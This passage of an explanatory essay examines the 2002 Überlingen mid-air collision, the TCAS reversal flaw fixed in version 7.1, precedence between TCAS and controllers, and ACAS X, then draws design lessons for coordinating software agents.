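The controller saw on his display that the Tupolev was descending as he had ordered, assumed the problem was solved, and turned back to the Airbus without checking whether the order was still right. His screen updated only every 12 seconds, so he couldn't have seen that the Boeing was also descending until 20 seconds before the collision.

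### Two orders that would each have worked

The BFU concludes that the controller's order came too late to keep the required distance but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't reacted. In a statement appended to the BFU's report, Switzerland adds that, according to a simulation, the TCAS advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

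The BFU found that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly, and blamed the Tupolev's crew for manoeuvring against the advisory without considering that the Boeing had probably received the opposite one. Russia objected that the Tupolev was already at 35,500 feet when the controller reported traffic above it, so climbing would have seemed to take it towards that traffic. Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew, listening on the same frequency, had heard the Tupolev being told to descend and could have avoided the collision.

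Russia's first point helps explain why the crew kept descending, but not their original choice, because the traffic report came after the advisory to climb. In its second point, Russia expects a lot of the Boeing's captain. He was alone at the controls until 22 seconds before the collision because his copilot had gone to the lavatory, and his training required him to follow the advisory at once.

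### Why no reversal came

A reversal would have changed the Boeing's instruction to "climb" and the Tupolev's to "descend". The Tupolev was already descending, so only the Boeing's crew, who were following their advisories, would have had to change what they were doing. If they had received "climb" 20 seconds before the collision and started climbing five seconds later, they would have gained about 375 feet while the Tupolev continued to descend (author's calculation, which ignores the time needed to stop the Boeing's descent).

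The two timing conditions allowed a reversal for about 23 seconds, from nine seconds after the first advisory until four seconds before the collision. But the Tupolev had started descending only slightly earlier than the Boeing, and the aircraft stayed at nearly the same height. Eight seconds before the collision, they were less than 100 feet apart vertically.

The Boeing's crew made this worse by following the advisory to increase their descent, which the BFU found reduced their vertical distance from the Tupolev. The two TCAS units coordinate the direction of their advisories but not whether to strengthen them. TCAS therefore strengthened an advisory that no longer worked, and the crew's compliance kept the aircraft too close together for a reversal.

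### The new reversal condition

Version 7.0 of TCAS II, the collision avoidance system, doesn't reverse an advisory if two aircraft converging in altitude stay within 100 feet of each other. *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a presentation by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, lists this flaw as a contributory factor at Yaizu and Überlingen. Version 7.1 can detect that the other aircraft isn't complying and reverse the advisory anyway, so the pilot who is following TCAS hears "climb, climb now".

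The FAA calls this situation a "vertical chase with low vertical miss distance", according to the Flight Safety Foundation. It can arise when either crew manoeuvres against its advisory, or when an aircraft without TCAS moves in the same vertical direction as the other aircraft. The new condition covers both cases because it depends only on how the aircraft are moving.

EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) gives a mid-2002 estimate of how often the old logic failed. It puts the probability of a late reversal while the other aircraft is manoeuvring against its advisory at 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour in European airspace, or about once in 213,000 flight hours. At that rate, an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would experience one every 71 years, but a fleet of 5,000 such aircraft would experience about 70 a year (author's calculations with invented fleet figures). Most of these late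 reversals would end without a collision. The report also lists five real events between January 2001 and July 2002, including the two described here.

This fault occurs often enough across a continent to matter, but too rarely for any one crew to learn from experience. In *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, Chludzinski (2009) tested the new version on computer-generated encounters, which can include many more of these cases than pilots would ever meet. The change to the reversal logic was proposed in 2004.

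Installation took longer still. According to IFALPA's *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation, new aircraft flying in the European Union needed version 7.1 from March 2012, and older ones needed it before December 1, 2015, more than 13 years after Überlingen. ICAO, the United Nations agency for aviation, set later deadlines of January 2014 for new installations and January 2017 for existing ones. In the meantime, aircraft with different versions shared airspace, since the versions are compatible.

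### From "adjust" to "level off"

Version 7.1 also changed the announcement "adjust vertical speed, adjust". Pilots who heard it were supposed to climb or descend more slowly, but it didn't include the direction or size of the adjustment. They had to read the permitted rate from an instrument, and it could be 0, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet per minute.

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) reports that some pilots unintentionally did the opposite of what the advisory required. Others slowed their climb correctly but climbed past the altitude where the controller had told them to stop, which could trigger an advisory in an aircraft above them.

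In version 7.1, the announcement is "level off, level off", and the required vertical speed is always zero. According to the FAA, the purpose is to make it clearer that the pilot has to reduce vertical speed. A pilot who could safely have kept climbing at 500 feet per minute now has to stop climbing, but pilots can carry out the advisory without working out what it means.

### Which directive takes precedence

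Pilots in 2002 had several rules about conflicting directives, and the rules disagreed. The BFU compared them:

- A technical annex published by ICAO warned pilots never to manoeuvre against an advisory, but few pilots would have looked for the warning there.
- ICAO's operating procedures left the choice to the pilot's best judgement.
- The manufacturer's guide told pilots to follow advisories but also called TCAS a backup to air traffic control.
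- The Tupolev's manual described the correct execution of controllers' instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument.
- Guidance from European regulators in 1998 told pilots to follow the advisory if a controller's instruction contradicted it, but it didn't apply to the countries responsible for these two aircraft.

Fullbrook reports that Japanese investigators, after studying the Yaizu case, asked for TCAS to take precedence over controllers. The BFU asked for the same on October 1, 2002, three months after the collision. It wanted pilots to follow an advisory whether the contrary instruction came before, during or after it. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to an advisory. ICAO's procedures now require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's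 instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

Under OpenAI's rule for AI agents, the later of two equally ranked instructions prevails. That rule would have favoured the controller at Überlingen, because he repeated his order after the TCAS advisory. TCAS takes precedence because it has newer information and has coordinated with the other aircraft, regardless of which instruction came last.

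TCAS takes precedence only until it announces "clear of conflict", when the pilot returns to the controller's instructions. Before that, a controller who knows about the advisory must not try to change the aircraft's path. But the controller usually learns about it from the pilot by radio. At Überlingen, that report took 23 seconds and then failed to reach the controller. The BFU recommended that aircraft send their advisories to controllers automatically. Without that, a controller can still unknowingly issue a contrary order, and the rule works only because the pilot knows to ignore the order.

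### How ACAS X weighs a reversal

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as the 100-foot condition. Its successor, ACAS X, uses tables that a computer calculated in advance. Designers assign a penalty to each undesirable event, with the highest for a near-collision and much lower ones for disturbing the crew, strengthening an advisory or reversing it. They also specify how likely aircraft are to move in different ways. The computer then works backwards from the closest approach to find the advisory with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. In flight, the system looks up the best advisory every second.

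Suppose a near-collision costs 1,000 and a reversal costs 10. (These numbers are invented.) If keeping the advisory carries a 3% risk of a near-collision and reversing it carries a 1% risk, the expected costs are:

keep: 0.03 × 1,000 = 30

reverse: 0.01 × 1,000 + 10 = 20

The system reverses the advisory. If the risk of keeping it were only 1.5%, the penalty for keeping it would be 15, and the system would not reverse. With these penalties, the system reverses only if doing so lowers the risk by more than one percentage point. The real calculation also takes into account that the system can still reverse a second later, when it has better information but less time.

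This replaces a fixed threshold with a comparison, so there is no vertical distance below which a reversal is impossible. But the comparison is only as good as the penalties and probabilities it uses. If designers assumed that pilots nearly always comply, the tables would be slow to react to a pilot who doesn't.

ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* introduced standards, applicable from November 3, 2022, for two forms of the system. ACAS Xa is for large commercial aircraft, and ACAS Xo adds modes that prevent unwanted alerts, for example when aircraft approach parallel runways. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists these and TCAS version 7.1 as the only systems that meet Europe's current requirements.

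### What software agents can borrow

The most useful idea for software is to judge a directive by its results. The Zurich controller confirmed that one crew was complying, while version 7.1 checks whether the aircraft are moving apart. In the event example, a planning agent that has announced the change to the 19th should check the bookings instead of counting acknowledgements. It would then also notice if the correction had reached an agent too late.

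The "level off" change also applies to written corrections. "Move the event back a week" is a relative instruction. An agent that receives it twice, perhaps after a restart, may move the event from the 12th to the 19th and then to the 26th. "Hold the event on the 19th" gives the same result however often the agent reads it.

Designers can also have the system correct whichever agent will respond. If one crew disobeys, TCAS can give the other crew a directive that fits what the first is doing. This is only sometimes possible with software agents. Two aircraft are equally safe whichever one climbs, but the event's principal doesn't consider the 12th and the 19th interchangeable. If the catering agent can't be reached and is still working towards the 12th, the booking agent shouldn't go back to that date unless the principal agrees.

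Other parts of the design depend on conditions that software agents lack. A pilot following TCAS can climb, descend or limit the vertical speed, and each of these has an opposite, which isn't true of many of the far more numerous options open to an agent with a browser and a payment account. Even in aviation, a sudden change of course can do harm, as it did near Yaizu, where 100 people were injured.

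TCAS can also use an aircraft's altitude and speed to predict where it will be in 30 seconds. Nobody has a comparable formula for how many guests will buy train tickets in the next hour, so a table like the one in ACAS X would rest largely on guesses. The TCAS units on two aircraft also share a protocol and a rule for breaking ties, while agents from different companies may not report what they have done.

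Finally, aviation can train everyone who has to obey instructions. This training had limits at Überlingen. All the pilots at the controls had completed TCAS training, but only the Boeing's crew had practised responding to advisories in a simulator, because the Tupolev crew's simulators had no TCAS.
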